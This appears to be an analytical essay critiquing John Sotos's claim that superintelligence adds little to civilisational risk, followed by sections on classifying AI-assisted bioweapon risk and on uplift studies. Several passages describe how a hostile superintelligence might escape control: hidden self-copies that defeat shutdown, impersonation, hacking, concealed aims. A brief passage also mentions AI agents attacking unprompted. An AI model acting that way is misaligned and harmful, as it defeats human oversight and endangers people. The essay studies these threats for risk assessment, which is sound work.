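In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos ranks threats almost entirely by the number of people who could cause a disaster. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel with a master's degree in AI, accepts that a hostile superintelligence could destroy civilisation. But he thinks that many people already can, or soon will be able to, and that one more destroyer would hardly change the odds. He concludes that concerns about superintelligence are at most secondary and possibly superfluous.

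He considers both extinction and the collapse of civilisation, by which he means a loss of technology so severe that people could no longer send signals to other stars.

### Central systems, peripheral systems and savants

A machine with no link to the outside world can't hurt anyone, however clever or hostile it is. Sotos therefore separates a central system, which makes decisions, from the peripheral systems it acts through. Nuclear arsenals, laboratories and power grids are peripheral systems, and so are words, because a message can persuade someone to act.

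Sotos locates the danger in the peripheral systems that a mind controls. An asteroid has no mind and could still kill billions. Joseph Stalin had an ordinary human brain, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos remarks that Stalin could not have done this with the same brain in Switzerland.

He calls software a "savant" if it far exceeds people in only one or a few fields, such as a program that predicts how proteins fold. A person who uses such a program has superhuman ability in that field, but still decides whom to harm, and everything else, with human judgement.

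His argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence can do harm only through peripheral systems.
2. Peripheral systems that could end civilisation already exist, and people control them.
3. People with savant software can pose each of these threats before a superintelligence can.
4. A superintelligence would therefore add one actor to those who can already end civilisation.
5. Where many people can end civilisation, one more actor adds little risk.

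Sotos illustrates the third step with a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a machine designs a plague and tricks people into making it. He calls the scenario valid but thinks worrying about it today is misguided, because malicious people could do the same thing sooner with savant software. He adds that savant software must come first, since a superintelligence has to excel in every field and so must contain such software.

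That last claim is too strong. A general system could become expert in biology at the same time as in everything else, so no separate savant would precede it. Sotos also defines a superintelligence as one that beats people in "virtually all" fields, not all of them, and his diagram shows one that falls short in three of twenty. Biology could be one of those three. Still, narrow programs came first in chess, so it is reasonable to expect a biology savant before a superintelligence, even if logic doesn't require it.

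### One more actor among 3,000

The last two steps depend on a formula that Sotos (2017) derived in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long technological civilisations are likely to last, on Earth or elsewhere in the galaxy.

Let N be the number of actors who can end civilisation, and P the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance that one actor does nothing for a year is 1 − P. If the actors behave independently, the chance that all N of them do nothing for y years is (1 − P)^(Ny). The median lifespan of civilisation is the value of y at which this chance has fallen to one half:

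median lifespan in years = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When P is small, the median is close to 0.69 / (N × P), so doubling either the number of actors or the danger from each one halves it.

Sotos supposes that 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation's median lifespan is then 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of biologists.

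A superintelligence might be more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos shows that an actor with k times the usual P counts as k ordinary actors, as long as no single P is above about 0.1. A machine 100 times as dangerous as a biologist would then count as 100 more biologists, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". But he doesn't mention that, by his formula, it would shorten the median by more than seven years.

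### A superintelligence at 5% a year

Sotos then considers a machine that is far more murderous than people. He starts from a 2008 Oxford survey of researchers, whose median answer was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill at least a billion people before 2100. To be generous, he raises this to 5% every year, which makes the machine as dangerous as 50,000 biologists. He argues that a world with 50,000 capable people is nearer and more probable than software with the goal of killing everyone.

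But he never adds the 50,000 to his example of 3,000. Doing so cuts civilisation's median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. The loss from the machine is then about 218 years, compared with 28 days in his first calculation. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of people. The medians for people alone are from Sotos, and the figures in the last two columns are new calculations with his formula.

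| People able to end civilisation | Median lifespan, people alone | Median with a superintelligence at 5% a year | Risk the machine adds over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years | 60 percentage points |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years | 35 percentage points |
| 180,000 | 3.8 years | 3.0 years | 2 percentage points |

The superintelligence is unimportant only in the bottom row. By the same arithmetic, a superintelligence that poses a 5% risk each year is more dangerous than all the people with savant software together, unless those people alone would give civilisation a median lifespan of less than about 13.5 years. Anyone who thinks civilisation will probably survive those people until the 2040s therefore can't use this formula to dismiss the risk from superintelligence.

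Sotos's 5% was also less generous than it looks, because the survey figure allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence before 2100, while his calculation assumes one already exists. Someone who saw a 10% chance that a hostile superintelligence would ever appear, and a 50% chance that it would then kill a billion people, would also have answered 5%.

Those most worried about loss of control would choose a far higher number than 5% a year. In the extreme case described in Sotos's earlier paper, a single actor who is certain to act reduces the median lifespan to zero, however many others there are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe follow no standard method and depend on personal judgement. The one-in-a-million figure for biologists is also a guess, and Sotos thinks it is probably too low.

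### The ceiling effect

Sotos also argues that "no superintelligence can bring more risk than humans leave open," however hostile it is, because total risk can't exceed 100%. If 3,000 people without moral restraint had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point to the risk in that time.

This is true, but his example requires much more dangerous people than those in his formula. To produce a 99% risk in 20 years, each of the 3,000 would need a yearly chance of about 77 in a million. At the formula's one in a million, they produce a risk of about 6%, so superintelligence could add up to 94 percentage points. (The 77-in-a-million and 6% figures are also new calculations.) The 100% limit on total risk keeps superintelligence's addition small only if the risk from people is already close to 100%.

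The ceiling also applies when superintelligence is the larger risk. If a superintelligence were 99% likely to end civilisation within 20 years, malicious biologists could add at most one percentage point, and someone could argue equally well that biologists are unimportant. Sotos gives people priority because he expects them to become dangerous first.

He notes the odd consequence that progress in computing could reduce the threat from superintelligence by making biological savants more powerful, since the extra danger from people would leave less for the machine to add. This would reduce the machine's share of the danger without making anyone safer.

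His advice has a similar difficulty. He wants society to reduce N, for example by making it harder to turn biology into a weapon. If governments cut the number of capable people from 180,000 to 3,000, then by the table's calculations a superintelligence risk of 5% a year would shorten median lifespan by 218 years, up from about ten months. Sotos's programme would therefore make superintelligence the leading danger if it worked, and society would be poorly prepared if it had done no research on the subject by then.

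Swoboda and colleagues examine a related view, which they call the argument from human frailty. The argument is that AI becomes an existential danger only through human failings such as recklessness and malice, which society has good reasons to reduce anyway, so AI takeover scenarios need few resources of their own. They answer that a good reason to do one thing is not a reason to neglect another, unless someone shows that doing both costs too much. Sotos says that resources are limited, but he doesn't estimate what either kind of work would cost or achieve. His formula measures how much danger each actor adds, which is not enough to decide how to spend additional money.

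### Eleven quiet years

The case for ignoring superintelligence is strongest if 180,000 people are capable of ending civilisation. Sotos got that number by counting scientists who published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He suggests that anyone with such knowledge might be able to create, or at least copy, a plague that ends civilisation. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation would have a median lifespan of 3.8 years.

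Sotos doesn't compare this with what has happened since, but his formula allows a rough test. If 180,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 16%. Nobody has done it in the almost eleven years since the end of 2015. The chance of eleven years in a row without this happening would have been about 14%. That is not astonishing, but it gives some reason to think that the estimates of the number of people, the danger from each, or both are too high.

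However, only survivors can make this observation. If someone had killed everyone in 2019, nobody would be here to count the years without an extinction. Anyone who can count them will find an unbroken run, whether the yearly risk was 16% or zero. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence.

The caveat applies less to a collapse than to extinction. Sotos's definition includes disasters that leave people alive without advanced technology, and those survivors could remember what happened. The caveat applies even less to failed attempts, which leave plenty of witnesses. If 180,000 people had the means and some of them the will, there should have been failures as well as successes. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on an effective altruist forum, describes past bioterrorism as extremely rare and feeble and attributes this mostly to limited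 technology, which suggests that few people have had the means.

In an earlier paper, Sotos is more cautious about the number, calling the count of about 180,000 authors a maximum, partly because some people publish under more than one name. Sotos also says that far fewer were actually engineering organisms, and that only about two people could end civilisation at the time, the leaders of the United States and Russia. On this reading, the 180,000 are people who might become dangerous after a few more advances in biotechnology.

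That reading fits the quiet years well, but it no longer supports the claim that superintelligence would add little to the danger that people pose now. According to the earlier paper, a civilization with two leaders able to destroy it could have a median lifespan of 1,000 years if each had no more than about a 0.035% chance of ending it each year. Adding a superintelligence with a 5% yearly chance would cut the median to about 13 years, though Sotos doesn't make this calculation either. His conclusion then becomes a forecast that the number of capable people will grow enormously before a superintelligence appears.

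Sotos's ranking requires a much more pessimistic view of what people will do than other forecasters hold. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. Under Sotos's formula, the other two points correspond to only about 270 people at one in a million. The comparison is rough, because a collapse of civilisation is more likely than near-extinction, and the forecasters could be wrong.

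### Are all the actors alike?

In the simplest calculations, Sotos treats every actor as equally dangerous. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater risk of a biological attack comes from the many actors with few resources or from the small number of powerful ones. In their model, an attacker has to complete a series of steps, and more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each one. They found that an attack is more likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. When fewer steps are needed, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

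For example, suppose a strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each step and a weak one has a 10% chance. With five steps, the strong actor succeeds 59% of the time and the weak one 0.001% of the time, so one strong actor is as dangerous as about 59,000 weak ones. With two steps, the strong actor succeeds 81% of the time and the weak one 1% of the time, so one strong actor is only as dangerous as 81 weak ones.

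This supports both sides. If an attack requires many difficult steps, that favours ranking superintelligence above the crowd, because it would be the most powerful actor of all. But savant software could make some of the steps easy or unnecessary, and then the crowd would matter more, as Sotos predicts. *Who Should We Fear More* also finds that the hardest step does most to limit attackers, so it matters whether software can help with that step.

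One of Sotos's examples shows how much a single exceptional actor can matter. In case money was the main obstacle to getting such a weapon, he counted the people and families worth at least $1 billion in 2021 and found 2,755. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median survival time would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15% chance per year, the median would fall to 4.2 years. He uses the example to show how dangerous people are, but a hostile superintelligence could just as easily be the exceptional actor.

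*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* divides the danger by type of actor and attributes most of it to terrorists and other groups outside government, as Sotos would expect. But it puts AI systems that act on their own in a separate category, which it says might end up larger than all the human categories. It calls this breakdown very uncertain.

### Are they independent?

The formula also assumes that no actor's behaviour affects another's. People break this assumption when they imitate one another's attacks, or when a war gives many of them a motive at once. AI breaks it more severely, because thousands of copies of one model could share a flaw and work towards the same end, and a superintelligence could recruit people, arm them or turn them against each other. Sotos can allow for a stronger machine by counting it as many people, but the formula would still treat 50,000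 coordinated workers as if they acted independently.

Sotos argued in 2017 that his medians are a best case, because differences between actors make civilisation's prospects worse than the average P suggests. This is correct when some people are known to be more dangerous than others, but not when the uncertainty is about everyone at once. Suppose there is an even chance that all 180,000 people each pose a danger of two in a million a year or that none of them poses any, perhaps because a plague that could end civilisation is impossible. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of eleven years without a catastrophe rises from 14% to 51%. Sotos claims only that nobody can rule out such a plague.

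### Can a superintelligence make its own weapons?

The list of existing weapons may be incomplete, because a superintelligence could invent new ones. Sotos answers that it would have no need to, because it could use any dangerous systems people have left unprotected. This is a good reason to protect those systems, but once people have done so, the superintelligence would have a reason to invent something else.

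His comparison between Stalin and Switzerland also doesn't account for how a central system with enough skill can acquire peripheral systems it didn't start with. In early 1917, Lenin was living in Zurich with little more than his writings and a small group of followers. He returned to Russia that April, took power in November and had a secret police force by the end of December.

Sotos's better answer is that inventions take time to build. Even if a machine became superintelligent within minutes and immediately thought of a perfect plan, someone would still have to make the billions of virus doses or the worldwide network of transmitters if the plan required them. That would give people time to notice and interfere. How much time would depend on how much the machine could do with existing factories and networks, and on whether it could hide its aims.

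### Defences against a better planner

Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above beetles, and so might evade every defence. Sotos thinks this belief is dangerous because it could lead people to give up. He argues that defences are worth having even if a superintelligence never appears, because malicious people already exist. He also argues that a superintelligence need not be all-seeing or invulnerable, pointing out that snakes have tiny brains, yet bite about five million people a year and kill 100,000 of them.

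The example of snakes shows that a stupid creature can hurt a clever one, but not that it can keep control, since people decide where snakes may live.

Sotos models a good defence on the American system for controlling nuclear weapons, which engineers have spent decades designing so that no unauthorised person can launch one. He contrasts it with the supply of food, water and energy, which depends on the internet without comparable protection. He recommends assuming the worst about whoever is in charge and limiting what the tools can do.

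Swoboda and colleagues doubt that limits of this kind would hold. They are responding to Richards and colleagues, who similarly argued that a superintelligence could kill on a large scale only if people gave it access to the right infrastructure. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it wouldn't need permission. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into military networks through flaws that nobody else had found. It could also store copies of itself in many places so that attempts to switch it off would fail.

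Many of the measures that stop people rely on human weaknesses, so they may not stop a machine. Terrorists have to find accomplices, who may inform on them. They fear prison, they tire, and the police can arrest them after a failed attempt. A machine with hidden copies could keep trying. If a defence stops 99 attempts in 100, a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%.

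Physical defences depend less on who the attacker is. A respirator filters the same particles whether a person or a machine designed the virus. *The four pillars*, a plan for biological defence, proposes the same four kinds of protection that Coefficient Giving lists. Its reasoning is close to Sotos's: nobody can predict every weapon a creative enemy might design, so defences should not require knowing the attacker or the weapon in advance.

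Even an imperfect defence could help against an AI system. A commenter on the forum essay about biological risk pointed out that such a system might expect its operators to shut it down within a year, and so might attack "when its chances of success are relatively low". A defence that lowered those chances further could save many lives. It could also lead the system to wait, which would give people more time to discover its plans.

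Of Sotos's recommendations, hardening physical systems therefore holds up best against the objections. It helps against human attackers now and may also help against a superintelligence later. People who most fear losing control of AI can support it without accepting his ranking, although they would not rely on it alone.

### Narrow AI as a danger in its own right

Transformer's more recent *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* shares Sotos's concern with savants. It argues that talk of AGI makes people overlook nearer threats and lets sceptics dismiss every warning about AI by dismissing AGI. But a malicious expert who wants to make a biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological abilities, and a criminal can carry out large cyberattacks without a general model.

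The article also gives a reason to expect narrow dangers first. AI has improved unevenly, so models exceed people at some tasks and fall well behind them at others. If this continues, the first society-wide threats will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest, almost exactly like Sotos's savant.

An earlier paper, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), had taken the idea further. It divided the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous, such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation, into separate narrow tasks, and predicted that each would be easier to study than "intelligence" as a whole. This is a sensible way to organise research, but it can miss what happens when one system has all of these abilities. A system that can hack, plan and manipulate people can do things that three separate programs could not.

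Transformer agrees with Sotos that narrow software in human hands is dangerous enough and likely to become a serious threat sooner, but it doesn't draw his conclusion. It accepts that loss of control depends on AGI, says that AGI poses "unique and terrifying risks of its own", and asks people to worry about both. Its argument needs no estimate of how many people could end civilisation, and can be right even if the number is three, because it never claims that one danger makes the other unimportant.

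Neither argument fits software that acts without orders but is far from superintelligent very well. Sotos's scheme distinguishes people with savants from a superintelligence. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit neither description, since nobody had told them to attack and few people would call them superintelligent. If such agents gained access to tools that could end civilisation, they would count towards Sotos's N alongside the biologists. N could then grow much faster, because a company can start another thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, while training a biologist takes years.

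## If AI helps to make a bioweapon, is that an AI risk or a biological one?

Suppose a small sect uses a language model to plan a pandemic, buys supplies from a firm that doesn't check its customers, and releases a virus that kills 50 million people. Sotos would blame people, because the sect's members chose to kill and the software only made them more skilled. A virologist would probably call the disaster an engineered pandemic, and a computer scientist might call it misuse of AI. Each description is accurate, so a list of threats can count the same 50 million deaths two or three times.

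### One disaster under several headings

People sort disasters by who caused them, by the means used, or by the point at which someone could have stopped them. The police would class the sect's attack as terrorism, next to bombings. A hospital would class it as infectious disease, since doctors treat patients the same way whether or not AI helped to make the virus. The attack would also fit the category "malicious use of AI", used by a panel that the medical journal *The Lancet* convened.

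Classifying the case by where the harm could have been prevented gives several more answers. The AI company could have built a model that refused to help, the supplier could have checked its customer, and health officials could have detected the outbreak sooner. Road accidents can be hard to classify for the same reason. When a drunk driver skids on ice, the police may record a drink-driving case while the highway department records an untreated road.

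The risk of nuclear war also overlaps with AI risk. If a faulty AI system reported an incoming attack and a president launched missiles in response, one analyst could count the war as a nuclear disaster and another as an AI disaster.

### How shares add up to more than 100%

In Metaculus's Ragnarök series, forecasters estimate how likely each of several technologies and hazards is to be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. A commenter on an effective altruist forum added up the estimates, got 150%, and suspected that some categories overlapped, especially AI with nuclear war and AI with biology. The total may have changed since, because forecasters revise their answers.

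An invented example shows how overlap could produce that figure. Imagine 100 possible catastrophes:

- 20 involve only AI
- 15 involve only biotechnology
- 15 involve only nuclear weapons
- 30 involve both AI and biotechnology
- 20 involve both AI and nuclear weapons.

The ranking depends on what the analyst does with the 50 catastrophes that involve two technologies.

| Counting rule | AI | Biotechnology | Nuclear weapons | Total |
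|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every technology involved | 70 | 45 | 35 | 150 |
| Count shared cases under AI only | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| Count shared cases under the weapon only | 20 | 45 | 35 | 100 |

The 100 catastrophes are the same under all three rules, but AI ranks first under two of them and last under the other. Dividing every figure in the top row by 1.5 would reduce the total to 100, but AI would still rank first, and there would still be no reason to prefer that rule.

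The forum commenter's 150% doesn't prove that half of all likely catastrophes have two causes. The forecasts may come from different people, and even one person's forecasts may be inconsistent. A total above 100% is coherent if a question asks whether AI played any part in a catastrophe, but if it asks for the main cause, a total that high means that the forecasts conflict.

Double counting can also distort estimates of neglectedness. A writer might count AI-assisted pandemics as part of AI risk but count spending on respirators and disease detectors as biosecurity. AI risk would then look more neglected than it is, because the writer has included the harm but left out some of the money spent on preventing it. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, could appear in either budget.

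### Dividing one risk between two technologies

Analysts who want a total without double counting have to divide the shared risk between AI and biotechnology. In an invented example, the risk of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.2% a year with biotechnology alone and 0.5% a year once attackers also have AI. Without biotechnology the risk is zero, because there would be no pathogen for AI to help make.

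Removing AI would lower the risk from 0.5% to 0.2%, a reduction of 0.3 percentage points. Removing biotechnology would lower it to zero, a reduction of 0.5 points. The two reductions add up to 0.8 points, which is more than the whole risk, because the 0.3 points of risk that require both technologies are counted twice.

One solution is to imagine adding the technologies one at a time, record how much each raises the risk, and average that technology's results over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this method in 1953 to divide the gains from a joint effort among its contributors.

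| Order in which the technologies arrive | Risk AI adds | Risk biotechnology adds |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology, then AI | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| AI, then biotechnology | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The averages add up to 0.5 points, so nothing counts twice. Biotechnology gets all of the 0.2 points that it causes alone, and the two technologies split the other 0.3 points equally.

Dividing the risk this way is useful for charting total risk or splitting a shared bill. If a government wanted AI and biotechnology companies to pay jointly for a vaccine stockpile, it could ask them for 30% and 70% of the cost. But splitting the extra danger equally is a convention about fairness. Someone who blames the newcomer for all of it would charge the AI companies 60%.

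The shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the causes. Suppose the attack is impossible without commercial suppliers of biological materials, and the analyst lists them separately from the rest of biotechnology. The same method then gives AI 0.10 points, a third less than before, and gives suppliers and the rest of biotechnology 0.20 each.

A funder should compare how much risk each measure would prevent, rather than divide a budget by these shares, because no grant will remove AI or biotechnology from the world. If $10 million spent on safeguards in AI models prevented a third of the risk that AI adds, it would cut the risk by 0.1 points a year. If the same money spent on detectors and respirators prevented a tenth of the whole risk, it would cut it by 0.05 points. The safeguards would then be the better purchase, even though AI has the smaller share. But if attackers could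 get around most of the safeguards, so that they prevented only a tenth of the risk AI adds, or 0.03 points, the detectors and respirators would be better.

The reduction in risk from complete removal is the more useful figure for the funder, because it sets an upper limit. In this example, a measure that works only by denying attackers the help of AI can lower the risk by at most 0.3 points, since 0.2 points existed before AI arrived.

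### Should defenders act on biology or on AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI amplifies existing risks. They accept that AI can make biological attacks more dangerous, but object to treating this as an "AI safety" problem to be solved with methods such as alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). They would instead make society more resilient to the underlying danger, in this case pandemics.

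The best reason for this approach is that biological defences work no matter how an outbreak began, while chatbot safeguards help only against attackers who use chatbots.

But AI can add more risk than the biological threat carries without it, as in the worked example, where AI adds 0.3 points to an original risk of 0.2. Biological defences are also slow to build. An AI company can change a model's safeguards much faster than a country can refit its hospitals, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe how governments ignored years of advice on pandemics.

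People who prefer to act on AI see it as a common source of several dangers. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the *New York Times* journalist Ezra Klein on 29 September 2026 that AI had crossed danger thresholds in both biology and cyberattacks early that year. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called for a supervisory layer of safeguards and monitoring in all AI models. Such a layer could hinder both people trying to make a virus and people trying to shut down a power grid, whereas a vaccine could help only against the virus.

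Gates partly acknowledged the gaps in this remedy. He said anyone can take an open-source model, which its developer has published for others to download and modify, and switch off the monitoring. He therefore said such models should run only on platforms where governments can check the safeguards. That rule would apply to companies that rent out computing power, but it is hard to see how it could be enforced against someone who already has a copy on a private machine.

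Safeguards also restrict honest users. Gates complained that Anthropic had made the filters on its Mythos and Fable models so strict that people asking about cancer end up with its smaller models. A filter that stops more attackers will usually stop more doctors too, because both use much of the same knowledge.

The two approaches can work together, and Gates wants governments to have more expertise in biosecurity as well as in AI.

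### Leaving misuse out of the definition

People commonly defined AI risk more narrowly when AI systems were much weaker. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed bio-terrorism, climate change, nuclear winter and catastrophic developments in AI as separate ways humanity could die out this century, then dealt only with AI.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020) focuses on "prepotent" AI, meaning a system that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people would be unable to stop. Its nine types of dangerous scenario include the accidental release of such a system, its deliberate release, and unsafe races to develop AI. None of the nine describes a person using an ordinary AI system to make a pathogen.

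Oddly, this means that deaths from the same virus could be classified differently depending on who released it. If a prepotent system released the virus to get people out of its way, the deaths would clearly belong to the subject Critch and Krueger set out to study. If a terrorist released it with help from a chatbot, the deaths would fit more naturally under bio-terrorism, although the victims and the vaccine would be the same.

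Critch and Krueger kept their subject narrow for practical reasons. They were writing for AI researchers and wanted to connect technical research to one concrete outcome, human extinction. Methods for keeping a powerful system under control may do little to stop a criminal who controls a weaker one. Critch and Krueger also thought that the AI systems in use in 2020 were too limited to pose existential risks, so classifying an AI-assisted plague was less pressing.

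They did see a connection between AI and other dangers, but mostly as a way to reduce them. They wrote that safe and powerful AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes. AI may help to develop vaccines as well as weapons, so the 0.3 points in the worked example should stand for AI's effect after subtracting the attacks it helps to prevent or contain. If AI helped defenders more than attackers, the figure would be negative, and removing AI would make people less safe.

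A narrow definition of AI risk does no harm as long as everyone knows that it is in use. Otherwise, someone may compare an estimate that excludes misuse with one that includes it, and mistake the gap for a disagreement about how dangerous AI systems themselves are.

### Gates compares AI with nuclear weapons

In the Klein interview, Gates called AI "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near" and added, "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing." *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects this with Gates's fear of biological weapons. Gates told Klein that AI could already enable a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions of people. He said AI could help researchers design a pathogen "worse than smallpox", and that small groups could now do what had once required a state's resources.

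He was therefore comparing nuclear weapons with a combination of AI, biotechnology and people who want to kill. Two days earlier, on NBC's *Meet the Press*, he had described the weapon as "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools". If he had classified the risk by what does the killing, he would have said, from the same facts, that engineered pathogens make nuclear weapons look like nothing. That claim is older and close to one Joy made in 2000, and it could be true even if AI were dangerous in no other way.

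In an interview two weeks earlier, NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), Gates listed his worries as biosecurity, cybersecurity, jobs, people's emotional dependence on machines, and control. By "control" he meant that bad people might control AI or that it might be out of human control. These categories can easily overlap, since a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus belongs under both biosecurity and control.

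The nuclear comparison is weakest on the number of deaths. Gates spoke of hundreds of millions and, on *Meet the Press*, of a billion. The highest estimate for a nuclear war is more than five times that last figure, and even a much milder war would kill a great many people.

His comparison is stronger on the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. If small groups could make a pathogen worse than smallpox, potential attackers would far outnumber nuclear-armed states, and no government could deter them all by threatening to strike back.

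His best-supported argument is about oversight. He told NPR that the American government employs many people who understand nuclear weapons and rockets because it paid to develop them. Private companies developed modern AI, so the government is "playing catch-up". Officials' lack of preparation is a reason to worry about AI, but it doesn't show that AI is the largest danger.

Gates's biological estimates are harder to interpret. According to Tech Brew, he believes the risk of bioterrorism is about 50 times higher than that of a natural pandemic. He may be comparing expected deaths, in which case a rare attack with a very deadly virus could account for the difference. He can hardly be comparing how often such events happen, because if nature produced a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 once a century, bioterrorists would have to cause one every two years. A reader can't check the figure without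 knowing what he meant by risk.

Gates's comparisons have also become more severe. In January 2026, *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) reported that he had compared the danger to the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed perhaps 15 million people in its first two years. By September he was speaking of a billion deaths. New models released in between gave him a reason to revise his view, but nobody outside a laboratory can easily tell whether the danger grew nearly that much.

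Gates doesn't dismiss loss of control, but he told interviewers that misuse is the more imminent risk. So he can agree with people who call AI the greatest danger but disagree with many of them about what the danger is. A minister who heard only that Gates considers AI the greatest danger might fund research on superintelligence, when Gates was mainly arguing for monitoring chatbots and preparing for pandemics.

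### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

The largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on biology found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

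The novices attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus that isn't known to cause disease. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety filters turned off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result. The judges didn't know which group each participant was in.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
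|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The small difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. The advantage in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059). It was significant among those who attended regularly (p = 0.025), but comparing only those people is less reliable because dropping out may not have been random.

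When final success is rare, partial progress can give more information. Hong and colleagues followed participants through 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, the team combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

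The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when participants needed specific genetic sequences and materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the other group but asked for the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

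The trial found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect because only nine people completed the core tasks. The results for those tasks alone are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

About one in 15 beginners completed the core sequence in eight weeks with only the internet to help them. They had a well-stocked laboratory, which most criminals would lack, and completing a teaching version of the work is far from causing a pandemic. Still, some of the difficulty that protects people from amateurs evidently lies in getting equipment and materials, and governments can regulate access to those whatever happens in AI.

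### Better answers on a screen

AI helped far more when the work took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little biological experience on difficult problems from eight biosecurity-related question sets. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87).

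Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four question sets where the team could compare them. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become better biologists. The AI models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

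The study was smaller than the laboratory trial and had weaker controls. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the questions online. The tests also measured whether participants could answer correctly, not whether they could do laboratory work such as keeping a cell culture alive.

That probably explains most of the gap between a fourfold gain and a 1.4-fold one. If the hardest step does most to limit attackers, as Sandberg and Nelson found, advice helps less when that step is a skill learned through hands-on practice. A biology test score does not measure that step, so it is an incomplete measure of danger.

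### What newer models add

Both studies used models from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the most recent evidence comes largely from the companies that make them.

Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found in its own trials that its Claude 4 models notably improved people's ability to plan how to acquire biological weapons. These results contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Earlier trials of this kind had involved as few as eight to ten people.

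In June 2026, Anthropic described its safety tests in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic agrees with Gates that the newest models can give serious help to dangerous people. But Gates said that small groups can now design new pathogens, which conflicts with Anthropic's warning about attackers with ample resources. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a finding that lets it sell the model, and outsiders can't fully repeat its tests.

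The findings don't contradict the laboratory trial either, because they concern different people. A beginner may fail at the lab work however good the advice is, while a trained team already has the manual skills and may be held up by the kind of problem a model can solve. If so, AI most increases the danger from people who were already dangerous, and tests on undergraduates will understate that increase.

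How much the label matters depends on how much AI raises the risk of biological attacks. AI accounts for more than half of that risk only if it more than doubles it. With the invented starting risk of 0.2% a year, a 1.4-fold increase would add 0.08 percentage points, and most of the danger would remain even if attackers had no AI. A fourfold increase would add 0.6 points, and acting on AI would look much more urgent.

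Neither the laboratory trial nor the computer study gives that multiplier, because both measured how well people did at tasks they had agreed to attempt. The risk also depends on how deadly the weapon is and how many people try to make one, which AI could change too.

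## What do probability estimates say, and how far can they be trusted?

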